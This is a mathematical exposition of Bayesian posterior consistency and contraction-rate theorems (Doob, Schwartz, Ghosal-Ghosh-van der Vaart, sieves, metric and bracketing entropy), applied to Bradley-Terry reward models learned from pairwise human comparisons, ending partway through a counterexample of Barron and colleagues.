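# Posterior consistency via sieves and metric entropy, and whether it guarantees convergence for Bayesian reward models

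## Learning a reward function from comparisons, and what posterior consistency means

A Bayesian analyst begins with a prior distribution over something unknown, observes data, and updates to a posterior distribution. The posterior is consistent if it concentrates around the true value as observations accumulate. Mild conditions ensure this when the unknown consists of a few numbers, but when it is a whole function, consistency can fail even under priors that look reasonable. Statisticians have spent decades studying conditions that prevent this failure. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions* (Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, 2000) gives conditions that also establish how fast the posterior converges. The model must have limited complexity, and the prior must put enough probability near the truth and almost none on any part of the model that is too complex.

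Developers of language models face an unknown function of this kind when they train on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it. Any reward model fitted to finitely many comparisons is wrong somewhere. A posterior over reward functions is one way to express where it might be wrong, and consistency is close to a minimal requirement for such a posterior.

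### One prompt, two responses, one label

Take the prompt x, "Why is the sky blue?", with a short response y and a long response y'. An annotator reads both and picks one. The usual assumption is that a hidden reward function r scores each response, and that the Bradley-Terry model turns the two scores into a choice probability:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

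If the short response scores 3 and the long one 2, the annotator prefers the short one with probability σ(1), about 0.73. The standard way to fit a reward model is to maximise the likelihood of the observed labels under this formula, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the logistic curve from three assumptions: every response has a fixed true utility; each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias and picks whichever response then looks better; and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the 73% reflects differences between annotators rather than randomness in any individual annotator's choice.

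A Bayesian puts a prior Π on r in place of a single best fit. Write z = (x, y, y') for a comparison and g(z) = r(x, y) − r(x, y') for its reward difference, and let s be +1 when the annotator picks y and −1 otherwise. After n independent labels, Bayes' rule gives any set B of reward functions the posterior probability

$$\Pi(B \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\int_B \prod_{i=1}^n \sigma\big(s_i\, g(z_i)\big)\, d\Pi(r)}{\int \prod_{i=1}^n \sigma\big(s_i\, g(z_i)\big)\, d\Pi(r)}.$$

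The comparison distribution Q, which generates the prompts and response pairs, cancels out of the ratio. For example, suppose the prior for the sky question allows only g = −1, 0 or 1, with probability one third each. One vote for the short response changes these probabilities to 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49. If ten annotators vote and seven choose the short response, they become 0.01, 0.31 and 0.68.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

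Adding 100 to the scores of both responses leaves every choice probability unchanged. So does adding any function f(x) of the prompt to r, because f(x) cancels in the difference between the scores. Rafailov and colleagues call reward functions that differ in this way equivalent, and call the ambiguity a "well-known under-specification issue". They also show that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal policy when training penalises divergence from a reference model, so the ambiguity does no harm for their purpose.

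*The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) shows that if the unknown is split into θ₁ and θ₂, and the likelihood depends only on θ₁, then the posterior of θ₂ given θ₁ equals the prior of θ₂ given θ₁, however much data arrives. Here θ₁ is the reward difference g, and θ₂ is the level of the prompt, say the average m of the two scores. If the prior makes the scores independent normal variables with variance 1, then m is independent of g and keeps its prior variance of ½. The variance of r(x, y) therefore falls from 1 towards ½ and no further.

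The distribution of the level m can still change if the prior correlates it with the difference g. For example, if y has a prior variance of 4 and y' a variance of 1, again with means of zero, then learning from the labels that g is 1 shifts the mean of m from 0 to 0.3 and reduces its variance from 1.25 to 0.8. This change comes entirely from the prior correlation, because the annotators' labels give evidence only about g.

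If every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the posterior can be consistent only for reward differences, and only for the comparisons that Q produces. Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work normalises rewards to average zero for every prompt. This picks one representative from each class of equivalent functions and adds no information. Sun and colleagues recommend considering comparisons between responses to different prompts. With these, f(x) no longer cancels, and if the comparisons link all the prompts, only one common constant remains free.

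Consistency is not hard to prove for a fixed, finite list of items once the constant is removed. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, prove it for rankings of items such as school essays. They constrain the scores to sum to zero, use a Gaussian prior with full support on the scores that meet this constraint, and require that every pair keep a positive share of the comparisons in the long run. The result holds even when earlier outcomes influence the choice of the next pair. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) contains a related result for a Bradley-Terry model with finitely many weights and a temperature. If the comparisons are independent, the features differ in every direction and the prior has full support, the posterior concentrates on the single best-fitting parameter value, provided one exists.

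Language-model rewards cannot be treated as separate scores for a fixed list of responses. Sun and colleagues point out that each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 labels, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Collecting more data also adds new responses rather than more comparisons of the old ones. Estimation therefore requires assuming that r depends on features that responses share, which makes the unknown a function of those features.

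### Consistency at a fixed truth

Szabó and van der Vaart (2023), in *Bayesian Statistics*, define consistency from outside the Bayesian's own point of view. Fix a true reward difference g₀ and generate all labels from it. The posterior is consistent at g₀ if, for every ε > 0,

$$\Pi\big(g : d(g, g_0) > \epsilon \mid \text{data}\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty,$$

where d is some measure of distance. Convergence in probability gives weak consistency, and convergence with probability one gives strong consistency.

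The definition depends on d. A common choice is the Hellinger distance, the L2 distance between the square roots of two densities:

$$h(p,q) = \Big(\int \big(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

For example, the Hellinger distance between a 73% and a 50% chance of picking the short response is 0.24. For comparison data, h is the square root of the average squared distance over Q, so it measures error in choice probabilities on the kind of comparison annotators see.

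When the posterior is consistent, some point estimates converge to the truth, but others may not. Szabó and van der Vaart show that the centre of the smallest ball holding half the posterior mass always converges. The posterior mean of g may not, because a small probability of very large reward differences can move the mean far from the truth. Choice probabilities avoid this problem because they lie between 0 and 1. An argument by Ghosal and colleagues shows that the posterior mean of the choice probabilities converges in Hellinger distance whenever the posterior does.

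Posterior consistency means that the error of a reward posterior vanishes with more data. It doesn't guarantee correct error bars or safe decisions, which people who use the posterior probably also want. Error bars are correct if they have the right coverage, so that a 95% region contains the truth in 95% of repeated samples. Suppose an analyst accidentally enters every label twice in a model with one smooth parameter. The posterior still converges to the truth, but it is too narrow by a factor of √2 at every sample size, and its 95% intervals cover the truth only about 83% of the time. Decisions can be unsafe because training against the learned reward pushes a language model towards responses that Q may almost never produce, and an error that is small on average over Q can be large on those responses.

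### Doob's theorem

The oldest general result is Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem. It assumes that different parameter values give different distributions of the data, along with some measurability conditions. Then, for any prior, the posterior is strongly consistent at every true parameter value outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) works through the proof. As labels arrive, the posterior expectation of any integrable function of the parameter forms a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is its present one. This martingale converges, and because infinitely many observations determine the parameter, its limit is the function's true value. Reward functions violate the first assumption because r and r + f give the same distribution of labels. Reward differences satisfy it if two of them count as the same when they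 agree on almost every comparison from Q.

Doob's theorem allows consistency to fail on an exceptional set of prior probability zero, and Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999), in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, observe that it does not describe this set. They give an extreme case. If the prior is a point mass at a single g\*, the posterior stays at g\* whatever the annotators choose, so it is consistent if g\* is the truth and inconsistent otherwise. Doob's theorem still holds, because all the other values together have prior probability zero.

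The three-valued prior for the sky question has the same defect, though less obviously. The posterior is consistent if the true g is −1, 0 or 1. But if the true g is 2, 88% of annotators prefer the short response, while the posterior concentrates on g = 1 and its prediction converges to 73%. The posterior's spread still shrinks to zero, so the analyst could not detect the error from it.

Miller thinks the point-mass objection is misguided, and this seems right for finitely many parameters, because a prior density that is positive everywhere leaves an exceptional set of zero volume. Miller also concedes that the theorem doesn't guarantee consistency at any particular truth, and that in infinite dimensions the exceptional set can be very large even under a seemingly well-chosen prior. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) recounts David Freedman's proof from the 1960s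 that, in such settings, the pairs of truth and prior with a consistent posterior form a meagre set, meaning a topologically negligible one. Kleijn concludes that the theorem lacks a condition on the prior, not that Bayesian methods are hopeless for functions. An analyst who cites Doob for a reward posterior has shown that the posterior will converge to the truth with probability one under the analyst's own prior, so the assurance is rather circular.

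### Schwartz's theorem

Lorraine Schwartz supplied the missing condition in 1965. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-likelihood ratio between the true density p₀ and a candidate p:

$$K(p_0; p) = \int p_0 \log \frac{p_0}{p}.$$

If 73% of annotators truly prefer the short response and the candidate probability is 50%, the divergence is 0.111. Swapping the two probabilities gives 0.120, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It measures how fast evidence builds up against the candidate. After n labels, the likelihood of the candidate relative to the truth has typically fallen to around e^(−0.111n).

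In the version of Szabó and van der Vaart, Schwartz's theorem gives strong consistency at p₀ under two conditions:

- For every δ > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of densities p with K(p₀; p) < δ.
- For every neighbourhood U of p₀, there are statistical tests of p₀ against everything outside U whose false-alarm probability tends to zero, and whose probability of missing an alternative tends to zero uniformly over the alternatives.

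Unlike Doob's result, this one concerns a truth that the analyst names in advance. The proof starts by writing the posterior probability outside U as a ratio of two integrals, each divided by the likelihood of the truth. The KL condition keeps the denominator from shrinking exponentially fast, because candidates close to p₀ together have positive prior mass and their likelihood relative to the truth falls slowly. The tests make the numerator shrink exponentially, because they can always be sharpened until their error probabilities are below e^(−Cn) for some C > 0. The ratio therefore goes to zero.

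The bad priors above fail the KL condition. When the truth is g = 2, the nearest of the three permitted values is g = 1, at a divergence of 0.067, so the prior gives zero probability to any KL neighbourhood of the truth with a radius smaller than that. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for consistency. Kleijn gives an example with densities on an interval of unknown location, where the posterior is consistent even though the divergence between any two locations is infinite.

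The theorem's guarantee also depends on the choice of neighbourhood. For weak neighbourhoods, which constrain only the averages of bounded continuous functions, suitable tests always exist, so the KL condition is enough by itself. But Barron and colleagues object that weak neighbourhoods contain many distributions that do not resemble the truth in any practical sense. With comparison data, a reward difference that swings rapidly above and below g₀ across comparisons can match all those averages closely and still be badly wrong on nearly every comparison.

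Hellinger neighbourhoods exclude such functions, but the tests are harder to construct. Szabó and van der Vaart cover the alternatives with small balls, test p₀ against each ball, and reject p₀ if any test does. The false-alarm probabilities add up, so the number of balls matters. The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover it, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. For example, five balls of radius 0.1 cover the interval from 0 to 1, for an entropy of log 5, or about 1.6. A ball of radius M in d dimensions can be covered by at most (3M/ε)^d balls of radius ε, so its entropy grows only like d log(1/ε). The entropy of a space of functions with bounded derivatives grows much faster, like a power of 1/ε.

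Barron and colleagues count brackets instead of balls. A bracket consists of a lower and an upper function, a distance ε apart, and it encloses every function that lies between them at every point. For example, ten brackets of width 0.1 enclose all constant functions with values from 0 to 1. Bracketing entropy is the logarithm of the number of brackets needed to cover a set. Covering a set with brackets is a stricter requirement than covering it with balls. Two densities that are close in Hellinger distance can still differ sharply at a few points, whereas a bracket's upper function bounds the likelihood of everything inside the bracket on any possible data. The proof by Barron and colleagues needs only the upper functions.

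For a flexible prior over reward functions, the full set of candidates usually has far too much entropy for either count to work. Andrew Barron's refinement of Schwartz's theorem avoids this problem by allowing the proof to discard, at each sample size n, a set of functions whose prior probability is exponentially small in n. The sets that remain grow with n, but each is simple enough to test. This sequence of sets is called a sieve.

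## The theorem of Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, and its conditions for comparison data

Schwartz's theorem and Barron's refinement concern a neighbourhood of fixed size. They show that the posterior error eventually falls below any chosen ε, but not how the error depends on the number of comparisons. Theorem 2.1, the main theorem of Ghosal and colleagues, replaces the fixed ε with a sequence ε_n that shrinks as data accumulate.

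### The three conditions

The theorem measures the complexity of a set of densities 𝒫 by its packing number D(ε, 𝒫, h), the largest number of densities in 𝒫 that are all at least ε apart in Hellinger distance h. The packing number is almost interchangeable with the covering number N, because N(ε) ≤ D(ε) ≤ N(ε/2). For example, covering the interval from 0 to 1 needs two balls of radius 0.3, at most four points in it can be at least 0.3 apart, and covering it with balls of radius 0.15 needs four.

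Let the n observations be independent with density p₀, and let ε_n tend to zero slowly enough that nε_n² tends to infinity. Suppose there are a constant C > 0 and sets of densities 𝒫_n, the sieve, that satisfy an entropy condition,

$$\log D(\epsilon_n, \mathcal{P}_n, h) \le n\epsilon_n^2,$$

a sieve condition on the prior mass left outside,

$$\Pi(\mathcal{P}_n^c) \le e^{-(C+4)\,n\epsilon_n^2},$$

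and a prior-mass condition near the truth,

$$\Pi\Big(p : K(p_0;p) \le \epsilon_n^2,\ \int p_0 \Big(\log\frac{p}{p_0}\Big)^2 \le \epsilon_n^2\Big) \ge e^{-C\,n\epsilon_n^2}.$$

Then, for a sufficiently large constant M,

$$\Pi\big(p : h(p,p_0) \ge M\epsilon_n \mid \text{data}\big) \to 0 \quad \text{in probability.}$$

The prior may change with n, and the theorem also holds with total variation distance in place of h.

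Suppose a sieve's entropy at radius ε is 1/ε, the growth rate for functions of one variable with a bounded slope. The entropy condition becomes 1/ε ≤ nε², so the smallest possible ε_n is n^(−1/3). With 1,000 comparisons, ε_n is 0.1 and nε_n² is 10. The sieve can then hold at most e^10, or about 22,000, densities that are 0.1 apart. If C = 1, the prior must put at least 0.000045 of its mass near the truth and at most 2 × 10⁻²² outside the sieve.

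Ghosal and colleagues motivate the prior-mass condition with a counting argument. If covering the model takes about e^(nε_n²) balls, a prior that spread its mass evenly would give each ball roughly e^(−nε_n²), and the condition requires about that much mass around the truth, up to the constant C in the exponent. They concede that uniform priors do not exist in infinite dimensions, so the argument leaves only a rough requirement that the prior not put too little mass on any region where the truth might be.

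Enlarging ε_n makes both the entropy condition and the prior-mass condition easier to satisfy, so each limits how fast ε_n can shrink. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics* (Castillo, 2024) gives a version of the theorem with a separate sequence for each condition, in which the posterior contracts at the slower of the two rates. A simple class of reward functions therefore doesn't ensure fast learning if the prior puts little mass near the true function.

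Ghosal and colleagues also show that a posterior contracting at rate ε_n yields a point estimate within 2ε_n of the truth, so no prior can make the posterior contract faster than the best estimator converges. For densities on an interval whose square roots have α bounded derivatives, the best rate is n^(−α/(2α+1)), and they construct priors that achieve it.

When the unknown has finitely many parameters, entropy grows like log(1/ε), and the theorem's entropy condition gives a rate of √(log n / n), slightly slower than the correct 1/√n. A refinement in the same paper removes the logarithm. For each ε, it counts only densities that lie between ε and 2ε from the truth and are at least ε/2 apart. In a regular parametric model, this count does not grow as ε shrinks. For a fixed list of items, Jayasinghe and colleagues instead use a normal approximation to the posterior to obtain the rate 1/√K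 after K comparisons.

### The proof

As in Schwartz's proof, the posterior mass far from the truth is a ratio of two integrals:

$$\frac{\int_{h(p,p_0) \ge M\epsilon_n} \prod_{i=1}^n \frac{p}{p_0}(X_i)\, d\Pi(p)}{\int \prod_{i=1}^n \frac{p}{p_0}(X_i)\, d\Pi(p)}.$$

The proof bounds the denominator from below and the numerator from above, and compares the exponents.

**The denominator.** Keep only the densities in the prior-mass condition, and call this set B_n. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of their average likelihood ratio is at least the average of their log-likelihood ratios. That average is a sum of n independent terms. Its mean is at least −nε_n², because every density in B_n has a KL divergence of at most ε_n², and its variance is at most nε_n², because of the bound on the second moment. Chebyshev's inequality then shows that the sum stays above −2nε_n² except with probability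 at most 1/(nε_n²). So, with probability tending to one, the denominator is at least

$$e^{-2n\epsilon_n^2}\,\Pi(B_n) \ge e^{-(C+2)\,n\epsilon_n^2}.$$

This step is why the theorem needs more than the KL divergence. Schwartz could fix the neighbourhood, let n grow and rely on the law of large numbers. Here the neighbourhood shrinks as n grows, so the proof must also control how far the log-likelihood ratio deviates from its mean.

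**The tests.** Lucien Le Cam and Lucien Birgé proved that if two convex sets of distributions are at least η apart in Hellinger distance, some test based on n observations distinguishes them with both error probabilities at most e^(−nη²/2). Take a density p₁ at distance t from the truth. The ball of radius t/2 around p₁ is convex and lies at least t/2 from p₀, so a test of p₀ against the whole ball has errors of at most e^(−nt²/8). (Ghosal and colleagues print 1/2 in place of 1/8, but the inequality they cite gives 1/8. The correction affects only the size of M.)

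The set of all densities far from p₀ is not convex, so no single test of this kind deals with it. The proof cuts the far part of the sieve into shells at distances of Mε_n, 2Mε_n, 3Mε_n and so on, fills each shell with small balls, and rejects p₀ if the test for any ball rejects it. By the entropy condition, each shell needs at most e^(nε_n²) balls. The false-alarm probability of the combined test is therefore at most

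$$e^{n\epsilon_n^2}\sum_{j\ge 1} e^{-j^2M^2 n\epsilon_n^2/8},$$

which tends to zero once M²/8 exceeds 1. The probability of missing a far density in the sieve is at most e^(−M²nε_n²/8), because the test for its own ball is enough to detect it.

To bound the numerator, the proof sets aside the data on which the combined test rejects p₀, since they have vanishing probability under the truth. On the remaining data, the expected contribution of each far density in the sieve equals the probability that the test fails to reject p₀ when that density is true. If M² is at least 8(C+4), these contributions add up to at most e^(−(C+4)nε_n²).

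The tests do not cover densities outside the sieve, but the likelihood ratio of any density to the truth has expected value at most 1 under the truth. These densities therefore contribute, on average, no more than their prior mass, which the sieve condition also limits to e^(−(C+4)nε_n²). The whole numerator is at most twice this amount, and dividing by the bound on the denominator leaves 2e^(−2nε_n²), which tends to zero.

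### Why the sieve condition depends on C

The posterior mass outside the sieve depends on the prior mass there relative to the prior mass near the truth. Since the prior mass near the truth is itself exponentially small, it is not enough for the prior mass outside the sieve to tend to zero, even exponentially fast. If the sieve condition had a constant b in place of C + 4, the bound on the posterior mass outside the sieve would be e^((C+2−b)nε_n²), which tends to zero only if b exceeds C + 2. A tighter use of Chebyshev's inequality reduces this threshold to C + 1, so the 4 is only a convenient choice.

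If b were less than C, the prior could favour the untested densities over the neighbourhood of the truth by a factor that grows exponentially in nε_n². The proof would then give no guarantee, and Barron and colleagues construct a prior under which densities of this kind do retain posterior mass. Castillo states as a general lemma that a set loses all its posterior mass if its prior mass is negligible compared with e^(−2nε_n²) times the prior mass of the KL-type ball around the truth.

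The two prior conditions therefore have to hold with the same C. If the prior puts little mass near the truth, C must be large, and the prior must then leave correspondingly less mass outside the sieve. An analyst can't verify the sieve condition once and then consider different possible truths.

Raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule avoids the entropy condition. Castillo shows that the resulting fractional posterior contracts under a prior-mass condition alone. The proof above needs tests because the likelihood ratio of a density can have an expected value of exactly 1, however far the density is from the truth. The expected value of the ratio's α-th power is below 1 for such a density and falls exponentially with n, so no tests are needed. However, the bound on the squared error grows like 1/(1 − α), and the credible regions are often wider than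 those of the ordinary posterior.

### What M leaves open

The theorem is asymptotic, and its conclusion holds for some sufficiently large M that it does not specify. It therefore gives no error bound for a posterior computed from any given number of comparisons, such as 50,000.

We can try to get a numerical bound from the proof, which works when M is at least √(8(C+4)). This is 6.3 in the example with entropy 1/ε and C = 1. With 1,000 comparisons, the radius Mε_n is 0.63. A Hellinger ball of that radius around a 50% choice probability contains every probability from 2% to 98%, so the bound excludes very little. With a million comparisons, the radius is 0.063 and the range is 44% to 56%.

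Even these figures assume C = 1, and C depends on how much prior mass lies near the unknown truth. The failure probability for the denominator, 1/(nε_n²), is also 10% at 1,000 comparisons. Castillo remarks that such arguments can often give non-asymptotic results with fairly explicit constants, though some may be quite large. A contraction rate is better read as a description of how the error scales with the number of comparisons. At the rate n^(−1/3), halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons.

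### Ordinary entropy and bracketing entropy

Theorem 2.1 uses packing numbers, which measure ordinary metric entropy. It doesn't need bracketing entropy, although Barron and colleagues use brackets and a sieve. Packing numbers suffice because the proof uses them to count tests. Conditions on bracketing entropy come from other results, which have different conclusions.

The theorem of Barron and colleagues concerns consistency at a fixed radius. They define the δ-upper entropy H(𝒫, δ) as the logarithm of the smallest number of non-negative functions, each with an integral of at most 1 + δ, such that every density in 𝒫 lies below at least one of them. Their two assumptions are:

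- The prior satisfies the KL condition of Schwartz's theorem.
- For every ε > 0, there are sets 𝓕_n and positive constants c, c₁, c₂ and δ, with δ < ε²/4 and c < ((ε − √δ)² − δ)/2, such that for all large n the prior mass outside 𝓕_n is at most c₁e^(−c₂n) and H(𝓕_n, δ) ≤ cn.

The posterior mass of every Hellinger ball around the truth then tends to one with probability one. The values suggested for convenience are δ = ε²/16 and c = ε²/5. For a Hellinger radius of ε = 0.1, each upper function may then have an integral of at most 1.000625, and the number of upper functions may grow no faster than e^(0.002n).

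The constant c₂ can be any positive number and need not meet a threshold like C + 4. At a fixed radius, the denominator of Bayes' rule does not shrink exponentially fast, so any exponentially small prior mass is negligible beside it. The prior mass allowed outside the sieve depends on the prior mass near the truth only when the radius shrinks.

The proof by Barron and colleagues uses no tests. If an upper function is at Hellinger distance η from the true density, the square root of its ratio to that density has an expected value of at most 1 − (η² − δ)/2 for each observation. The expected value of the product over n observations therefore shrinks exponentially, and there are too few upper functions to offset this.

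Consistency at a fixed radius does not need brackets either. *Posterior consistency of Dirichlet mixtures in density estimation* (Ghosal, Ghosh and Ramamoorthi, 1999) used consistency theory to settle an open question about a popular prior for densities. *Bayesian Density Estimation* (Ghosh, 1998) states the general theorem, due to the same three statisticians, and describes it as an improvement on Barron and colleagues' result. The theorem keeps the KL assumption and the exponentially small prior mass outside the sieve, but requires only that the sieve's ordinary entropy, in total variation distance, be at most a small multiple of n.

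For rates, the main result with brackets is that of Shen and Wasserman (2001), in *Rates of Convergence of Posterior Distributions*, who worked independently of Ghosal and colleagues. Their condition on a rate r_n is an integral of the bracketing entropy H_B,

$$\int_{r_n^2/2^8}^{\sqrt{2}\,r_n} \sqrt{H_B(u/a)}\; du \le c\sqrt{n}\, r_n^2,$$

where a is a positive constant and c = (2/3)^(5/2)/512, or about 0.0007. They combine it with a prior-mass condition and, for models that are too large, a sieve. The integral controls the largest likelihood ratio over all distant densities at once, which is a stronger form of control than tests provide. The value of c shows how little such constants have to do with practical sample sizes. If H_B(u/a) were 1/u, the inequality would fail at r_n = 1 until n reached about ten million, although no two densities are ever more than √2 apart.

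Ghosal and colleagues use brackets to construct priors. They cover the model with brackets, rescale each upper function into a density, and give each of these densities equal prior mass. The true density is at most the upper function of the bracket that contains it, so its ratio to the rescaled upper function is at most (1 + ε_n)². The prior therefore satisfies a strong form of the prior-mass condition. If all densities in the model lie between two positive constants, the ratio is bounded even without brackets, and ordinary entropy is enough for this construction too.

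A set can need far more brackets than balls. Suppose comparisons are ordered along a line, and annotators split evenly on all of them except those in one narrow window, where 90% prefer the first response. The window contains 0.01% of the comparisons that Q generates and could be anywhere on the line. The choice models for all the possible windows lie within 0.005 of an even split in Hellinger distance, so one ball of radius 0.1 covers them. But a bracket must allow for the 90% preference at every window position in the models it encloses, so enclosing them all takes 22 brackets of size 0.1.

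Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) use brackets for another purpose in their work on reward learning, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They fit rewards by maximum likelihood and build a confidence set from all reward functions that fit nearly as well. They measure complexity with bracketing numbers and note that, for preferences, these are of the same order as covering numbers because each label has only two possible values. The windows above are consistent with this because Zhan and colleagues require a bracket to be narrow on every pair of responses, not just on average. Under that requirement, a covering ball must also be small everywhere, so one ball no longer covers all the windows.

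### Conditions on reward differences

For comparison data, an observation is a comparison z with a label s. Relative to Q, its density under the reward difference g is simply σ(s g(z)). Write ‖g‖ for the L2(Q) norm, the square root of the average of g(z)² over comparisons from Q. Then

$$h^2(p_g, p_{g_0}) \le \frac{\|g-g_0\|^2}{16}, \qquad K(p_{g_0}; p_g) \le \frac{\|g-g_0\|^2}{8}, \qquad \int p_{g_0}\Big(\log\frac{p_g}{p_{g_0}}\Big)^2 \le \|g-g_0\|^2.$$

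It is enough to prove each inequality for a single comparison and then average over Q.

The Hellinger distance between the choice probabilities for g and g₀ is the straight-line distance between two points on the unit circle. The point for g has coordinates √σ(g) and √σ(−g). Its angle θ satisfies tan θ = e^(−g/2), so θ changes with g at a rate of 1/(4 cosh(g/2)), which is at most 1/4. The angle between the two points is therefore at most |g − g₀|/4, and the Hellinger distance cannot exceed that angle.

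For the KL divergence, let A(t) = log(1 + e^t). Writing out the expected log-likelihood ratio gives

$$K(p_{g_0};p_g) = A(g) - A(g_0) - \sigma(g_0)(g-g_0).$$

Since σ is the derivative of A, this is the gap between A and its tangent line at g₀. The second derivative of A is σ(1 − σ), which is at most 1/4, so Taylor's theorem bounds the gap by (g − g₀)²/8.

The last bound holds because the slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. Changing g by some amount therefore changes the log-likelihood of either label by at most that amount.

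In the sky example, the true reward difference is 1 and the candidate difference is 0. The first two bounds are nearly tight here, since the Hellinger distance is 0.24 with a bound of 0.25, and the KL divergence is 0.111 with a bound of 0.125. The second moment is 0.21, well below its bound of 1.

*Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors* (2008) contains similar bounds for binary classification with a general curve in place of σ, and explains that the logistic curve is convenient because its bounds hold however large g and g₀ become. With a normal distribution function, as in probit regression, the log-likelihood of an unexpected label falls roughly with the square of g, and the bounds involve fourth powers of g − g₀.

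These inequalities turn the theorem's conditions into conditions on reward differences. Any g with ‖g − g₀‖ ≤ ε_n belongs to the KL-type ball, and densities that are ε_n apart in Hellinger distance come from reward differences at least 4ε_n apart in L2(Q). If 𝒢_n is a sieve of reward differences, it is therefore enough that

$$\log D(4\epsilon_n, \mathcal{G}_n, \|\cdot\|) \le n\epsilon_n^2, \qquad \Pi(\mathcal{G}_n^c) \le e^{-(C+4)n\epsilon_n^2}, \qquad \Pi\big(\|g-g_0\| \le \epsilon_n\big) \ge e^{-Cn\epsilon_n^2}.$$

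The conclusion still concerns the Hellinger distance between choice probabilities, because the inequalities hold in only one direction. Reward differences of 0 and 3 correspond to choice probabilities of 50% and 95%, which are 0.56 apart in Hellinger distance. Differences of 5 and 8 correspond to 99.3% and 99.97%, which are only 0.064 apart. Comparisons on which annotators nearly always agree therefore give little information about the size of the reward gap.

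The other direction holds when the rewards are bounded. If |g| and |g₀| never exceed B, the circle argument gives ‖g − g₀‖ ≤ 4.5 cosh(B/2) h(p_g, p_{g₀}). The posterior then contracts in L2(Q) at the same rate, but the constant grows exponentially with B, from about 7 at B = 2 to about 330 at B = 10.

### Supremum-norm covers

The remaining conditions involve brackets or likelihood ratios, and averages over Q do not control these. The supremum norm ‖g‖_∞, the largest value of |g(z)| over all comparisons, does. If ‖g' − g‖_∞ ≤ ε, the bound on the slope of log σ gives

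$$\sigma\big(s\,g'(z)\big) \le e^{\epsilon}\,\sigma\big(s\,g(z)\big)$$

for every comparison and either label. The function on the right has an integral of e^ε, so it is an upper function for the whole ball of radius ε around g. A cover of 𝒢_n by supremum-norm balls of radius log(1 + δ) therefore supplies everything that the theorem of Barron and colleagues needs:

$$H(\mathcal{G}_n, \delta) \le \log N\big(\log(1+\delta), \mathcal{G}_n, \|\cdot\|_\infty\big).$$

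Multiplying by e^(−ε) instead gives a lower function. The two functions form a bracket of Hellinger size 2 sinh(ε/2), which is almost exactly ε when ε is small, so the same covers also bound the bracketing entropy that Shen and Wasserman use. They similarly bound the bracketing entropy of the densities in their regression example by the supremum-norm entropy of the regression functions. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) builds brackets for preference data in the same way, by shifting the log-likelihood at the centre of each ball up and down by ε/2.

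Using supremum-norm balls also gives a stronger conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the posterior contracts with probability one, not merely in probability, if nε_n² grows faster than log n and the prior-mass condition holds for the set of densities with h²(p, p₀)·sup(p₀/p) ≤ ε_n². Every reward difference within ε_n ≤ 1 of g₀ in supremum norm gives a density in this set, because the left side of the inequality is then at most e·ε_n²/16.

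The supremum norm also helps when the analyst doesn't know Q. Since ‖g‖ ≤ ‖g‖_∞ for every Q, entropy and prior-mass bounds in the supremum norm are valid for every comparison distribution. These bounds can be loose, because they require accuracy even on comparisons that Q almost never generates.

Priors are usually placed on the reward function r rather than the reward difference g, but bounds for r convert easily to bounds for g. If two reward functions differ by at most ε/2 on every response, their reward differences differ by at most ε. So an ε/2-cover of the reward functions gives an ε-cover of the reward differences, and the prior mass within ε of g₀ is at least the prior mass within ε/2 of any r₀ that produces g₀. Adding a function of the prompt to r₀ leaves g₀ unchanged, so the analyst can choose the version of r₀ with the most prior mass around it.

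The problem therefore reduces to covering numbers and prior mass for reward differences. The analyst chooses the prior and the sieve, and can calculate the sieve's entropy and the prior mass outside it without knowing the true function g₀. The prior-mass condition involves g₀, so proving it requires an assumption about annotators' preferences, for example that g₀ has a certain number of bounded derivatives. Castillo stresses that the conditions should hold uniformly over the class of truths if the resulting rate is to be comparable with the best rate for estimators. The theorem also assumes that comparisons are independent and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward function, and no property of the prior can establish either assumption.

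## A prior that contains the truth and still fails

An early example of inconsistency fits the impression that prior mass near the truth is the theorem's essential condition and that the limits on complexity are technicalities of the proof. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, Diaconis and Freedman (1986) estimated the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape. They used a normal prior for the centre and, for the shape, a symmetrised version of the standard Dirichlet prior built around a Cauchy distribution. For some true shapes with three peaks, the Bayes estimate ends up near some γ ≠ 0 about half the time and near −γ otherwise, although the true centre is 0 and the ordinary mean and median both converge to it.

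Barron and colleagues point out that this prior violates the Kullback-Leibler condition, but they also construct a prior that satisfies it and still gives an inconsistent posterior.

### Densities that jump between 0 and 2

The observations are numbers between 0 and 1, and their true density is uniform. Half of the prior is on a smooth family with one parameter θ between 0 and 1,

$$f_\theta(x) = \exp\big(-\theta + \sqrt{2\theta}\,\Phi^{-1}(x)\big),$$

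where Φ is the normal distribution function. The KL divergence from the uniform density to f_θ is exactly θ. The prior density of θ is proportional to exp(−1/θ), which is tiny near zero but positive, so every KL neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior mass.

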